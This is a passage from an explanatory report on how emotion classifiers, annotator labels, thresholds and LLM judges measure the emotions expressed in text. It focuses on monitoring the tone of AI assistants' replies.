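BRIGHTER's scale let Öhman and colleagues separate disagreement about whether an emotion is present from disagreement about how strong it is. They measured disagreement about presence with entropy, which is 0 when raters are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. Average entropy ranged from 0.222 for anger to 0.457 for fear or anxiety. Among raters who saw the emotion, the typical gap between intensity ratings varied much less across emotions, from 17 percent of the available range for happiness to 22 percent for sadness.

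The two measures use different units, so they can't be compared to find which kind of disagreement is larger. But disagreement about whether an emotion is present varies much more from one emotion to another than the other kind does. Some of that variation may come from how common each emotion is, since an emotion that readers rarely see will produce many unanimous zeros. Disagreement about presence is the more serious problem for a monitor that counts labels, because it changes the count directly.

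Öhman and colleagues call these patterns "signatures" rather than causes. An annotator who has just chosen anger may, for example, find disgust easier to think of, and the study's data cannot rule this out.

Indirect language makes agreement even harder. *CEI* (2026) asked annotators to choose among Plutchik's eight emotions for 300 scenarios involving sarcasm, passive aggression, strategic politeness and similar behavior. They split three ways on 31.3 percent of the scenarios. The most common confusion was between anger and surprise. AI assistants are rarely sarcastic but almost always polite, so some of this difficulty probably applies to their replies.

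### What majority voting deletes

Most teams combine the annotators' choices into one set of labels before training a classifier, usually by majority vote. GoEmotions kept a label if at least two raters had chosen it, which is a majority when there are three raters but not when there are five.

Suppose three raters label the sample reply. One chooses remorse and optimism, another chooses disappointment, and the third chooses annoyance and optimism. Only optimism has two votes, so it is the only label kept. All three raters noticed something negative, but because they chose different words for it, a classifier trained on the result would learn that the reply is only optimistic.

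Voting can also change the apparent frequency of an emotion. In the kappa example, each annotator found fear in 5 percent of the texts, but if both must agree, only 2 percent are labeled as fear. The drop is steepest for emotions with low agreement, so voting also changes the proportions between emotions.

The GoEmotions rule removed about 4,000 comments on which no two raters agreed. Demszky and colleagues think these probably include many of the difficult and ambiguous cases. They released the comments for others to study but did not use them to train or test their own classifier. An operator who runs such a classifier on a model's replies has no panel of raters to remove ambiguous replies first.

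*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) raises two further objections to majority voting. Annotators whose experience helps them understand a text will be outvoted if they are in the minority. Voting can also make consistent annotators look inconsistent, because the same phrase can receive opposite labels in two texts if most annotators of one text find it offensive and most annotators of the other do not.

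### Ways of keeping the disagreement

The simplest alternative is a soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose each emotion. Ohman and Koufakou tried this on the Hemingway passages in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026). For the sentence "He was gone and the old man felt nothing", two annotators chose sadness and one chose surprise. A majority vote would keep only sadness, while the soft label is two-thirds sadness and one-third surprise.

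One study compared soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each emotion, with "hard" labels, which count an emotion as present if any annotator chose it. The classifier trained on hard labels made the best yes-or-no predictions, with an F1 of 0.616, against 0.607 for soft labels weighted by intensity and 0.589 for unweighted soft labels. It did worst on a measure of how far predicted probabilities were from the annotators' vote shares, where lower is better, scoring 0.681 against 0.548 for weighted soft labels and 0.577 for unweighted ones. Neither result is very surprising, and all the results come from single training runs on one novel. Still, they suggest that soft labels suit a developer who wants to know what share of readers would hear annoyance in a reply, but offer less to someone who only needs a yes-or-no alert.

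Soft labels lose information too. Öhman and colleagues illustrate this with three sets of answers:

| Situation | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two emotions at once | fear and anticipation | fear | no emotion |
| Competing readings | fear | fear | anticipation |
| Missing answer | fear and anticipation | fear | blank |

If the blank counts as "no emotion", all three have the same soft label, two-thirds fear and one-third anticipation, and a majority vote gives "fear" for each. Only the original answers show how the three differ, so Öhman and colleagues want projects to keep those answers, along with anonymous annotator identifiers.

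Another approach is to model each annotator separately. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues built a classifier with one shared core and a separate output for each annotator, then took a vote among the outputs' predictions. They tested it on Ekman's six emotions in GoEmotions. With all 82 annotators, it predicted the majority label better than an ordinary classifier for only two of the six emotions. Many annotators had labeled very few examples, and some had labeled none for a given emotion. With the 53 annotators who had made more than 1,000 judgments, it did better for four emotions, but the score ranges largely overlapped.

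The clearer benefit was a better measure of uncertainty. For nearly every emotion, disagreement among the separate outputs matched disagreement among raters better than standard measures of a classifier's confidence did. An operator could send replies on which the outputs disagree to a person.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, trained a language model to reproduce the whole distribution of annotators' answers, giving extra weight to the texts they disagreed on most. On a test of logical inference with 100 annotations per item, this brought the model's predictions 62 percent closer to the human distribution than training on majority labels did. On GoEmotions, ordinary classification scores improved only moderately. One reason may be the small number of raters, since three people can produce only vote shares of zero, one-third, two-thirds or one.

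Inoshita and colleagues tested whether the variety in a language model's repeated answers could stand in for human disagreement, which would be cheaper than using human raters. They collected 40 answers for every text from each of four models. The correlation between the models' uncertainty and the human raters' was only 0.20 to 0.24. A smaller classifier trained on GoEmotions reached 0.47, although it had probably seen many of the same comments in training.

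### Error or information

All these methods treat disagreement as worth keeping. The opposing view is that much of it comes from carelessness or misunderstanding, and that a classifier will learn more from cleaner labels. *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets* (2023) offers some support, since adding automatic label correction to a model of individual annotators improved its results in all six GoEmotions comparisons. But the study scored its models against the majority label, which presumes that the majority was right.

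The best-known audit of GoEmotions comes from Surge AI, a company that sells data labeling, and The Next Web (2022) reported on it that July. Surge AI asked its own workers whether the original labels on 1,000 random comments were reasonably accurate, and it counted strong errors in 308. Some are hard to dispute, such as "love" for a sarcastic comment about cold McDonald's food and "approval" for a comment that calls two children repulsive. The company blames the missing context and the raters' unfamiliarity with American slang and politics. Demszky and colleagues had cited evidence that Indian and American English speakers judge emotions along largely the same dimensions, but that evidence concerned tone of voice, so it has little bearing on how raters interpret jokes on Reddit.

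The 30 percent figure deserves less confidence than the examples because of how Surge AI judged the labels. Its workers evaluated an existing label instead of choosing their own without seeing it, and the company does not define a "strong" error or report how often its workers agreed with one another. It also had a commercial interest in finding mistakes. Sampling error is a smaller concern, at about three percentage points for 1,000 random comments.

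Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024) used a better design in *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*. They showed American evaluators texts from GoEmotions and two other datasets, each with the dataset's labels and a set from OpenAI's GPT-4, without revealing which was which. The evaluators consistently preferred GPT-4's labels. This suggests that the published labels are often not the ones American readers would choose. It doesn't mean that most of the human labels are wrong, because the researchers had removed every text on which the two sets were identical, and an evaluator can prefer one description while finding both acceptable.

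In a third check, described in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) had a language model review 80 GoEmotions comments and changed the labels of 31. They had deliberately included many suspicious cases, so this proportion does not estimate the dataset's error rate either. Retraining a classifier on the revised labels made almost no difference, as expected with only 31 of more than 43,000 training comments changed.

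GoEmotions therefore contains a substantial number of errors, but no audit has established how many. Filtering out disagreement would not necessarily remove them. Every label in the filtered version of the dataset has at least two votes, so any remaining mistake is one that at least two raters made. Raters can also disagree without anyone being mistaken, since readers can reasonably differ over whether an old man who "felt nothing" is sad. If the aim is to measure what a text conveys to its readers, the measurement should include disagreement among competent readers.

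The two are hard to tell apart in practice, and context helps most. A rater who chose "love" for the McDonald's comment would probably withdraw the label once someone explained the sarcasm, whereas two readers of Hemingway might know the whole book and still disagree. Niu and colleagues note that annotators who see the context generally come closer to the emotions that speakers themselves report, though *Emo Pillars* found that some utterances remained ambiguous even with context. Developers who monitor an assistant normally have the entire conversation and can show it to their annotators, which the GoEmotions team did not do.

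## Texts that carry more than one emotion

Annotators' labels overlap partly because one text can express several emotions. Psychologists rarely dispute that a person can feel similar emotions together, such as anxiety and fear, but they have disagreed since the early days of psychology about whether a person can feel opposed emotions, such as happiness and sadness, at the same time. Anyone who designs an emotion monitor takes a side in this dispute, often without noticing, by choosing what kind of output it produces.

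### Whether people can be happy and sad at once

Russell's circumplex has a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant, and in 1999 he and J. M. Carroll argued that any degree of happiness rules out sadness. They blamed many reports of mixed feelings on ambiguous questionnaires. When they asked people to name the unlabeled points on a seven-point scale from "not happy" to "happy", everyone gave the lowest of those points a negative name, such as "sad". A sad person might therefore circle a low number that a researcher reads as slight happiness. To avoid this, Carroll and Russell first asked people whether they felt happy, and asked how happy only if they said yes. They did the same for sadness, and only 11 percent of people reported both.

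Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001), in *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?*, asked these stricter questions of people in more complicated situations. At a theater in Ohio, they surveyed 70 people arriving to see *Life Is Beautiful*, a comic and tragic film about a father and son in a concentration camp, and 107 others leaving it. Ten percent of those arriving felt both happy and sad, compared with 44 percent of those leaving. Among students, 54 percent felt both when moving out of their dormitories, compared with 16 percent on ordinary days, and 50 percent felt both when they had just graduated, compared with 20 percent on ordinary days. Reports of other opposed pairs, such as calm and tense, did not become more common, so people were not simply saying yes to everything. About half the people in these situations reported no mixture, and Larsen and colleagues agree that people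 usually feel either happy or sad.

*Eliciting mixed emotions* (Berrios, Totterdell and Kellett, 2015) combined 63 experiments and found a moderate to large average effect of 0.77 on mixed emotions. The effect was smaller in studies that scored mixed emotion as the lower of two opposed ratings, so that someone who rated happiness 4 and sadness 2 got a 2. It was larger in studies that asked people directly about mixed feelings, perhaps because the question prompted people to report them.

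A skeptic can still say that people switch quickly between two feelings or, as Russell suggested, recognize the good and bad sides of an event without feeling both. Neuroscientists at USC Dornsife reported in 2024 that the brain shows distinct activity during bittersweet feelings, which counts against switching, but the British Psychological Society cautions that the work still needs to be replicated. Mixed feelings are probably uncommon anyway. *Mixed Emotions* (2017), a study of randomly chosen moments of inner experience, reports that most moments contained no feelings and that the rest usually contained only one.

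Russell argues that nobody can feel happy and sad at the same time, but he accepts that people can recognize good and bad in the same thing. The dispute is therefore easier to settle for expressed emotion, because a paragraph can convey both happiness and sadness even if he is right about what people feel.

### Together, in sequence, or one about another

A text can express two emotions in several ways. A writer who calls a farewell "bittersweet" expresses both at once. In the sample reply, frustration about the failed repair comes first, and hope about the next attempt follows. According to Berrios and colleagues, some critics of the idea of mixed emotions think that in most supposed examples, a person is likewise happy about one event and sad about another.

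An emotion can also be about another emotion. Schubert (2013), in *Emotion felt by the listener and expressed by the music*, imagines a fearful piece of music bringing back a happy private memory for a concertgoer. The concertgoer feels joy, notices that everyone else is sitting quietly, and becomes embarrassed about feeling joyful. An assistant that writes "I'm sorry I sounded so frustrated" similarly expresses remorse about frustration.

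A list of emotion labels doesn't record how the emotions in a text relate to each other. "I'm stuck, but I think I see a way through" would probably get the same labels as "I think I see a way through, but I'm stuck," although the first ends with a plan and the second with a problem. A developer who wants to know whether the model recovers from failure needs that order. Scoring each clause separately would preserve it, but would hide the context that readers use to interpret a phrase like "wrong again".

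### How the output format decides the answer

People's answers also depend on the response format. Pierce, Harp and colleagues (2026), in *Valence bias arises from both positive and negative responses to ambiguous stimuli*, showed people surprised faces, ambiguous scenes, and words such as "retreat". When participants had to call each item positive or negative, the typical participant in the larger of two studies chose "negative" 59 percent of the time. When they rated positivity and negativity separately, from 1 to 5, typical scores were almost equal, at 2.79 and 2.83. In the smaller study, the lower of a participant's two ratings averaged 1.97 for ambiguous items and about 1.5 for clear ones, a modest difference that a forced choice would have hidden.

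Classifiers have their own version of the forced choice. A typical emotion classifier first gives every category a raw number called a logit, which is higher when the category fits the text better. It then converts the logits into scores between 0 and 1, usually with one of two formulas. If *z* is the logit of one emotion, and *exp* is the exponential function, the formulas are:

softmax score = exp(*z*) / (sum of exp(*z*) over all the emotions)

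sigmoid score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

Suppose the classifier gives the sample reply the following logits.

| Emotion | Logit | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 2.0 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Anger | 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Joy | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Fear | −1.0 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Disgust | −2.0 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Surprise | −2.0 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

For sadness, exp(2.0) is 7.39 and the six exponentials add up to 15.23, so the softmax score is 7.39 / 15.23, or 0.49. Softmax scores always total 1, so one emotion's score can rise only if others fall. If a monitor keeps only the top category, it records "sadness". The sigmoid formula scores each emotion independently, so with a threshold of 0.5 the same logits produce the labels "sadness", "anger" and "joy".

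Softmax also discards how strong the evidence is overall. If every logit were 4 points lower, the softmax scores would be the same and the monitor would still record "sadness". The sigmoid scores would fall to 0.12 for sadness, 0.08 for anger and 0.05 for joy, and no emotion would reach the threshold. A softmax classifier without a neutral category therefore assigns an emotion even to text that expresses none, such as a list of file names.

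The example applies both formulas to the same logits to isolate what the formula does. In practice, a classifier learns its logits with one formula or the other, so two classifiers trained with different formulas would not produce identical logits. Demszky and colleagues chose the sigmoid for their GoEmotions classifier because a comment could have several labels, though 83 percent of the comments had only one. Assistants' replies are often much longer than those short comments, so they have more room for a change of tone.

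With a sigmoid, the operator has to choose a threshold, and that choice alone can change which labels the same text gets from the same classifier. For the sample reply, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 adds fear. Raising it to 0.75 removes joy, the only label that reflects the reply's hopeful ending. At 0.85 only sadness is left, and at 0.90 the reply gets no emotion label.

The threshold has no natural default. When Ohman and Koufakou searched for the thresholds that gave their Hemingway classifiers the best yes-or-no predictions, they found 0.35 for the classifier trained on hard labels from all three annotators and 0.10 for those trained on soft labels. A threshold of 0.10 would give the sample reply all six emotions. The low value makes sense for soft labels, because a classifier that has learned to predict vote shares should output about 0.33 when one annotator in three chose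 an emotion. But 0.10 was the lowest value they tried, so the best threshold may be lower. An operator who replaces one classifier with another therefore has to set the threshold again, and can't assume that the old and new rates are comparable.

### What Ekman's six categories leave out

Allowing several labels doesn't help if the right ones are missing. Ekman's list has one plainly positive emotion, joy. It has no label for apology, frustration, determination or curiosity, which are all common in AI assistants' replies.

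Demszky and colleagues grouped their 27 emotions under Ekman's six for a test. They put all the positive emotions, including gratitude, pride, relief and optimism, under joy. Remorse went under sadness, so an assistant that says "I'm sorry" more often will seem sadder. Curiosity and confusion went under surprise, along with everything else they considered neither clearly positive nor clearly negative, so a clarifying question such as "Which version are you using?" could count as surprise.

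Frustration isn't among the 27 either. *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (Fabozzi, Kim and Goetzmann, 2026) defines anger in its scoring guide as the "degree of frustration, irritation, or rage", which would put "I'm stuck" on the same scale as fury. That is defensible for people, who often get angry when something blocks them. But a developer who sees a rising anger score can't tell from it whether the model is hostile to users or is having trouble with their code.

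Ohman and Koufakou let annotators write in their own emotions when labeling Hemingway. In one passage the fisherman, weak from a long struggle at sea, tells himself to chew a raw fish well. One annotator chose disgust, anger and anticipation. Another chose anger and anticipation and wrote in "determination". The researchers removed the written-in labels before training because their classifiers predicted only Plutchik's eight emotions, and they note that this can make annotators seem to agree more than they did. For this passage, a classifier would learn only anger and anticipation from the second annotator.

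### What "neutral" contains

Many taxonomies add a "neutral" category. In GoEmotions, raters chose it both when they saw no emotion in a text and when they were unsure. Neutral makes up 26 percent of all the labels, and the label doesn't show which reason the rater had.

*Feelings are Messy* (2024) points out that feeling nothing and not knowing what one feels are different complaints, which clinicians study under different names. In *Individual differences in feelings of certainty surrounding mixed emotions* (2025), 311 people were less certain of their feelings when these were mixed, while stronger positive or negative feelings on their own went with more certainty. Those people were judging their own feelings, but if readers react to texts similarly, they are especially likely to label the texts with the most mixed emotions "neutral".

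LLM judges differ in how often they label comments "neutral". On a sample of 2,000 GoEmotions comments, Inoshita and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B used "neutral" 12 to 14 percentage points less than the human raters, and "disapproval" 16 to 27 points more. Qwen3-8B used "neutral" 16 points more than the humans. An operator who switched from one of the first three judges to Qwen could see the neutral share rise by nearly 30 points on the same comments.

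Thresholds can also put emotional texts in the neutral category. If a monitor records "neutral" whenever no emotion reaches the threshold, then with a threshold of 0.90 it records the sample reply as neutral, even though the reply's sadness score is 0.88. An "unsure" option for annotators and a separate count of near misses in the monitor would distinguish these cases from calm text.

### Multi-label schemes, intensity ratings and valence scores

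Developers have three main alternatives to a single label. The table shows what each might record for the sample reply, with invented numbers for intensity, valence and arousal.

| Scheme | Possible result | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-label | sadness, anger, joy | the strength and order of the emotions |
| Intensity, 0 to 3 for each emotion | sadness 1, anger 1, joy 1, others 0 | their order, and any emotion not on the list |
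| Valence (−100 to 100) and arousal (0 to 100) | valence −10, arousal 45 | which emotions are present, and whether they are mixed |

An intensity scale keeps all the information in a multi-label scheme, since any score above zero can count as a label, and it also separates mild annoyance from rage. *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses BRIGHTER's 0-to-3 scale. Fabozzi and colleagues use a finer one. They had ChatGPT write short conversational phrases and kept 1,177 of them. Two American annotators then scored each phrase from 0 to 100 for eight emotions, and also for valence and arousal. They trained two of Mistral's language models on 706 of these phrases and tested them on 295 others.

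They compared the models' scores with the annotators' using the concordance correlation coefficient:

2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂ / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)²)

Here *ρ* is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores, *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are their standard deviations, and *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are their averages. The concordance is 1 only if the scores match exactly. Suppose a model ranks the phrases perfectly but scores each one 30 points too high, and both sets have a standard deviation of 20. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the concordance is 800 / 1,700, or 0.47. The next table gives some of the results, multiplied by 100.

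| Scale | Classifier trained on GoEmotions | GPT-4, no extra training | Mistral 24B, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 22.6 | 64.7 | 80.2 |
| Fear | 56.3 | 57.9 | 80.5 |
| Sadness | 34.1 | 66.0 | 85.5 |
| Disgust | 8.4 | 60.0 | 63.7 |
| Optimism | 8.6 | 78.6 | 91.2 |
| Surprise | 29.5 | 52.9 | 62.3 |
| Valence | none | 93.3 | 96.6 |
| Arousal | none | 53.5 | 73.5 |

The first column shows why a classifier's score shouldn't be read as the strength of an emotion. A sigmoid score of 0.88 for sadness estimates how likely it is that the label applies, and a classifier can be almost certain that a text is slightly sad. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the classifier wasn't trained to measure intensity. Fabozzi and colleagues did train a set of small classifiers of the same type to measure it, and conclude from the poor results that such models can't capture intensity.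 That conclusion is too strong, because the training itself probably failed. One of these classifiers scored 0.8 out of 100 on valence, while even the smaller Mistral model scored 87.1 without any training for the task.

A score of zero on an intensity scale means the emotion is absent, but some models tend not to give it. Annotators gave 191 of the 295 test phrases a zero for optimism. On a 0-to-100 measure of how well a model identifies such cases, the trained 24B model scored 95.5 and GPT-4o-mini scored 15.4. A monitor built on GPT-4o-mini would report at least a little optimism in most text.

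The trained model also did fairly well on emotions missing from its training data. When the researchers left out fear, its score for fear was 70.6, compared with 58.0 before training and 80.5 with fear included. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to add "determination" without paying for new labels, but fear is an easy case because anxiety was still in the training data.

These results rest on the judgment of two people, who were instructed to imagine saying each phrase and score what they would have felt. This differs from rating what the phrase conveys to a reader, and it is a strange way to rate an assistant's reply. Intensity ratings also help only if annotators use the scale in the same way. In the Hemingway study, weighting soft labels by intensity no longer had an advantage on the vote-share measure when the researchers left out the annotator who had skipped most passages.

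Valence is the easiest of these properties to score. Inoshita and colleagues compared four LLM judges with human ratings of 2,000 sentences and found correlations of 0.49 to 0.67 for valence but only 0.19 to 0.34 for arousal. But using a single valence scale means accepting Russell's view. The guide that Fabozzi and colleagues gave their annotators reserves zero for neutral phrases, but a phrase that is equally positive and negative would have to be scored zero too. On such a scale, the sample reply scores about the same as "The file is in your downloads folder." Separate ratings for positive and negative emotion would distinguish the two, because the sample reply would get a moderate score on both ratings and the sentence about the file would get close to zero on both.

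## How a classifier turns a model's text into a label

Developers mainly classify emotions in text with word lists, networks trained on labeled text, or LLM judges, which can be as large as the model they monitor. Each method makes different kinds of mistakes, and researchers have tested them mostly on human-written text.

### Counting emotion words

The NRC Emotion Lexicon is a widely used list of 14,182 English words, described and used in *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). Crowd workers judged whether each word is associated with each of Plutchik's eight emotions, and with positive or negative sentiment. Every word therefore has ten entries, each 0 or 1.

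A scoring program splits a text into words, looks up each one in a word list and adds up the entries for each emotion. Suppose the list links "sorry" to sadness and "wrong" to anger, and has no entry for "stuck". The sample reply has 16 words, so it scores 1 out of 16, or about 6 percent, for both sadness and anger. It scores zero for every positive emotion, because it expresses hope through the phrase "a way through", and no single word in that phrase means hope.

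The method is easy to check, since an operator can see which word produced a score. But it ignores context, so "I'm not sorry" scores the same as "I'm sorry". Entries of 0 and 1 also don't record intensity. For example, "angry" and "furious" have identical entries in the NRC lexicon.

A word list can also work better for one language model than for another. According to *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), a study of emotional instability in language models, the most frustrated replies from Google's Gemma often contain "struggling" and "breath". Gemini's tend to contain "unacceptable" and "inexcusable", and Claude's contain "ugh" and "argh". A list compiled from Gemma's frustrated replies would miss many of Gemini's and understate how often Gemini sounds frustrated.

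### Training a network on labeled text

For GoEmotions, Demszky and colleagues started with BERT, a small language model that had already learned general patterns of English. They added a final layer with one output per category, then trained the network on 80 percent of the comments that still had a label after voting. They kept the rest for tuning and testing.

The network splits a comment into tokens and represents each token as a list of numbers. Layer by layer, it adjusts each list according to the others, so "sorry" gets different numbers in "sorry I'm late" and "a sorry excuse". The final layer turns the result into a logit for each category, and the sigmoid formula and a threshold convert these logits into labels. During training, a comment labeled only "remorse" should score close to 1 for remorse and close to 0 for everything else. The training program measures how far off the scores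 are and changes the network slightly to reduce the error. The network needed at least four passes through the data, but further passes made it fit the training comments too closely.

The classifier typically mislabels a rare emotion as a more common, related one, such as grief as sadness, pride as admiration or nervousness as fear. It can also learn to rely on any word that often accompanies a label. In GoEmotions, "sorry" is the strongest marker of remorse, "happy" of joy and "not" of disapproval. These associations are useful on Reddit, but an assistant may use the same words for other reasons.

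### Prompting a language model

An LLM judge can classify text from instructions alone, without labeled examples. Inoshita and colleagues gave their judges the 28 GoEmotions labels and told them to choose all that applied, to use "neutral" if the text expressed no specific emotion, and to return only a list. The judge generates its answer token by token, like any other reply, and an ordinary program extracts the labels.

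Researchers can prompt for ratings instead. Inoshita and colleagues had the same judges rate sentences from another dataset for valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. They asked how the text would make a reader feel, whereas in the first prompt they had asked what emotions the text expressed. The two questions can have different answers, since an insult expresses contempt but may hurt its reader.

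A low score on a numerical scale is often ambiguous. In *Gemma Needs Help*, a reply from Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2 for frustration because of a line of arithmetic that ended with "FORBIDDEN!" Readers would disagree about whether this shows mild frustration or only emphasis.

As mentioned earlier, three of the four judges overused negative labels on GoEmotions comments. All four also did badly on emotions that lack characteristic words. For each comment, Inoshita and colleagues compared the share of human raters who chose an emotion with the share of the judge's 40 answers that included it. The correlation across comments was between 0.63 and 0.76 for gratitude, depending on the judge, but only between 0.06 and 0.13 for nervousness. They also scored each emotion on how closely its label matched the wording of its comments, partly by counting words from the NRC lexicon. Judges tended to agree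 more with people on emotions with higher scores (a correlation of 0.51). LLM judges therefore seem to depend partly on the same clues as word lists, at least for short comments without context.

The human labels are part of the problem, because raters also disagreed with one another most about emotions such as nervousness. Inoshita and colleagues nevertheless advise against using a judge without human checks for any category with a correlation below 0.3. For GPT-5.4-mini, 16 of the 28 categories are below that threshold, including annoyance, disappointment and optimism, which are among the most likely labels for the sample reply.

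### What an F1 score measures

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the classifier's labels that match the annotators', and recall is the share of the annotators' labels that the classifier finds. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For disappointment, the GoEmotions network had a precision of 0.19 and a recall of 0.52, which gives an F1 of 0.28. It flagged about half the comments that annotators had labeled as disappointed, but fewer than one in five of the comments it flagged had that label. Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of the network's count to the annotators' count, which is 2.7 for disappointment. For relief, with a recall of 0.09 and a precision of 0.50, the ratio is 0.18. A monitor with the same errors would greatly overcount disappointment and undercount relief.

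The network's F1 averaged 0.46 over all the categories, with individual scores from 0.86 for gratitude to zero for grief. The average rose to 0.64 when Demszky and colleagues grouped the emotions under Ekman's six, and to 0.69 when they used only positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. These were the starting results for GoEmotions in 2020, and the team said they left much room for improvement.

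The increase from 0.46 to 0.64 doesn't make the six-category labels more valid. Suppose annotators label 100 comments "annoyance", and a classifier labels 40 of them annoyance, 35 anger and 25 something unrelated. With separate categories, it labels 40 percent correctly. If annoyance counts as anger, the 35 anger labels also become correct and the figure rises to 75 percent, although the classifier's judgments haven't changed.

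Grouping also changes what the label means. The anger group includes disapproval, so an assistant that writes "No, that's not how this function works" can count as angry. Joy had the highest score of the six, 0.82, but that group holds all the positive emotions, so the score mostly shows that the network could recognize a positive comment.

### How current systems compare

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compares recent systems on ten collections of social media text in five languages. Each system chose among joy, sadness, anger and fear. The table gives some of the average F1 scores. The trained network is the company tabularisai's multilingual emotion model, which the researchers trained further on either the dataset they were testing or a different one.

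| System | All ten datasets | GoEmotions | German part of BRIGHTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, instructions only | 0.706 | 0.563 | 0.854 |
| Network trained on the same dataset | 0.717 | 0.778 | 0.712 |
| Network trained on a different dataset | 0.553 | 0.517 | 0.560 |

The 0.778 for GoEmotions is not directly comparable with the 0.46 from 2020, because Piccolo and colleagues used only four emotions and removed texts with more than one of them. This excludes mixed replies like the sample.

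On average, GPT-6 Luna scored within about one point (0.01) of a network trained on the right dataset, but the results differed greatly between datasets. On GoEmotions, which had by far the most training examples (nearly 25,000), the trained network scored more than 20 points higher. It may have learned to recognize emotions better, or it may have learned the annotators' habits. A study by Niu and colleagues gives some support to the second explanation, because American evaluators preferred GPT-4's labels to the published ones. Some of the labels counted as GPT-6 Luna's errors could be reasonable ones that the annotators happened not to choose.

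With few labeled examples, however, a language model given instructions can outperform a trained network. Motger, Catot and Oriol (2026), in *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews*, tested classifiers on 938 sentences from app reviews, using Plutchik's eight emotions plus neutral. The best language model, given instructions and a few examples, reached an F1 of 0.642. The best single trained network reached 0.387, and a set of separate networks, one for each label, reached 0.450. Adding more than 2,000 invented reviews to the training data and giving more weight to rare emotions raised the single network's F1 by 0.204. Its score was then close to the language model's, and it used a small fraction of the computing time, which matters to an operator with millions of replies to score.

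Piccolo and colleagues also tested "decision models", which several companies released in September and October 2026. These return a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of free text, so they are convenient for a monitor that needs scores. OpenAI's version, which runs on GPT-6 Luna, was equally accurate and about five times faster.

The bottom row of the table matters most for monitoring. A network lost about 16 points when tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, even though all ten datasets contained social media text written by people. An assistant's replies probably differ more from any of these datasets than the datasets differ from one another.

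### Guessing the word a writer chose

In all these tests, the annotators' judgment counts as the correct answer. Shu and colleagues used the writer's own description instead. Their dataset, EXPRESS, contains 33,679 Reddit posts, averaging 259 words, in which people named an emotion with phrases such as "I feel" or "I am". The dataset includes 251 different emotion words. The researchers hid the emotion word and asked 14 language models to supply it.

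Given only instructions, the models gave the exact word between 5 and 32 percent of the time. GPT-4o did so 31 percent of the time, and 36 percent after seeing four similar posts with their answers. Also counting near-synonyms as correct if they had the same ten entries in the NRC lexicon raised GPT-4o's best result to 44 percent. Asking models to reason step by step did not help and made most of them less accurate.

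The models overused some words, such as "anxious", "grateful", "overwhelmed" and "frustrated", while people more often wrote "happy", "scared", "sad" or "tired". The models also tended to guess milder emotions than the writer had named, such as "angry" instead of "furious". An LLM judge with the same habits would often label text "frustrated" and rarely "furious".

These scores understate the models' ability, because the test hides the most informative word in the post and accepts only one answer or a close equivalent. Shu and colleagues showed three emotion experts 213 posts for which GPT-4o and the writer had chosen clearly different words, without saying who had chosen which. The experts' agreement was low (kappa = 0.21), but by majority vote they preferred the model's word 97 times and the writer's 89 times. They evidently found the model's guesses plausible even when the writer had used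 a different word.

This result is encouraging for monitoring expressed emotion, but it is a reason for caution when inferring what a writer feels, because the experts often preferred a word the writer had not used.

### What changes when a model wrote the text

An assistant's reply can be many times longer than a GoEmotions comment. An operator who scores each sentence separately has to combine the scores, and the method can change the label even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose a 30-sentence reply begins with an apology that scores 0.90 for sadness, and the other 29 sentences score 0.02 each. The reply looks calm if the operator averages the scores (0.05) but sad if the operator takes the maximum (0.90).

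Length alone may not make a large LLM judge less accurate. When Shu and colleagues gave GPT-4o full posts averaging 1,353 words instead of extracts averaging 353, its accuracy hardly changed. Unlike ordinary replies, though, each post had a blank that showed which emotion to look for.

A more serious problem is that assistants use emotional words for purposes that are rare in Reddit comments. The table gives some invented examples.

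| Passage in a reply | Possible label | What the passage does |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd be happy to help you cancel your plan." | joy | begins a routine answer politely |
| "Sorry, I can't open that file." | sadness | declines a request |
| "Your draft says, 'I hate this job.'" | anger | quotes the user |
| "'Get out!' the innkeeper screamed." | anger | gives a line to a character |
| "I'm so sorry about your dog. You must miss him." | sadness | sympathizes with the user |
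| "There's no reason to be afraid of this update." | fear | says that fear is unnecessary |
| "Grief often comes in waves." | sadness | explains an emotion |

A word list will make all of these mistakes if it contains the relevant words. On Reddit, "happy" is good evidence of joy because most commenters have no reason to write it otherwise. If an assistant opens most of its replies with "happy to help", the word is weak evidence of joy in any particular reply. A developer who changes that greeting could sharply lower the measured rate of joy.

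Polite apologies similarly distort the sadness rate, and the label for sympathy is even less predictable. GoEmotions has a suitable label, "caring", but its six-category version groups that label under joy, so a classifier could label condolences for a dead dog as joy or sadness depending on which words dominate.

A classifier can also label a text by its topic rather than the writer's attitude. The only two words strongly associated with grief in GoEmotions are "died" and "rip", so a classifier may label a history lesson that mentions deaths as grief. *Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation in Large Language Models* (Jafari, Lefever and Hoste, 2026) gives an example from a YouTube book review. The reviewer describes a heroine who kills and eats her former lovers, and says the book is good. The dataset's label is "contentment", which fits the reviewer's attitude, but GPT-4.1 labeled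 the passage "surprise".

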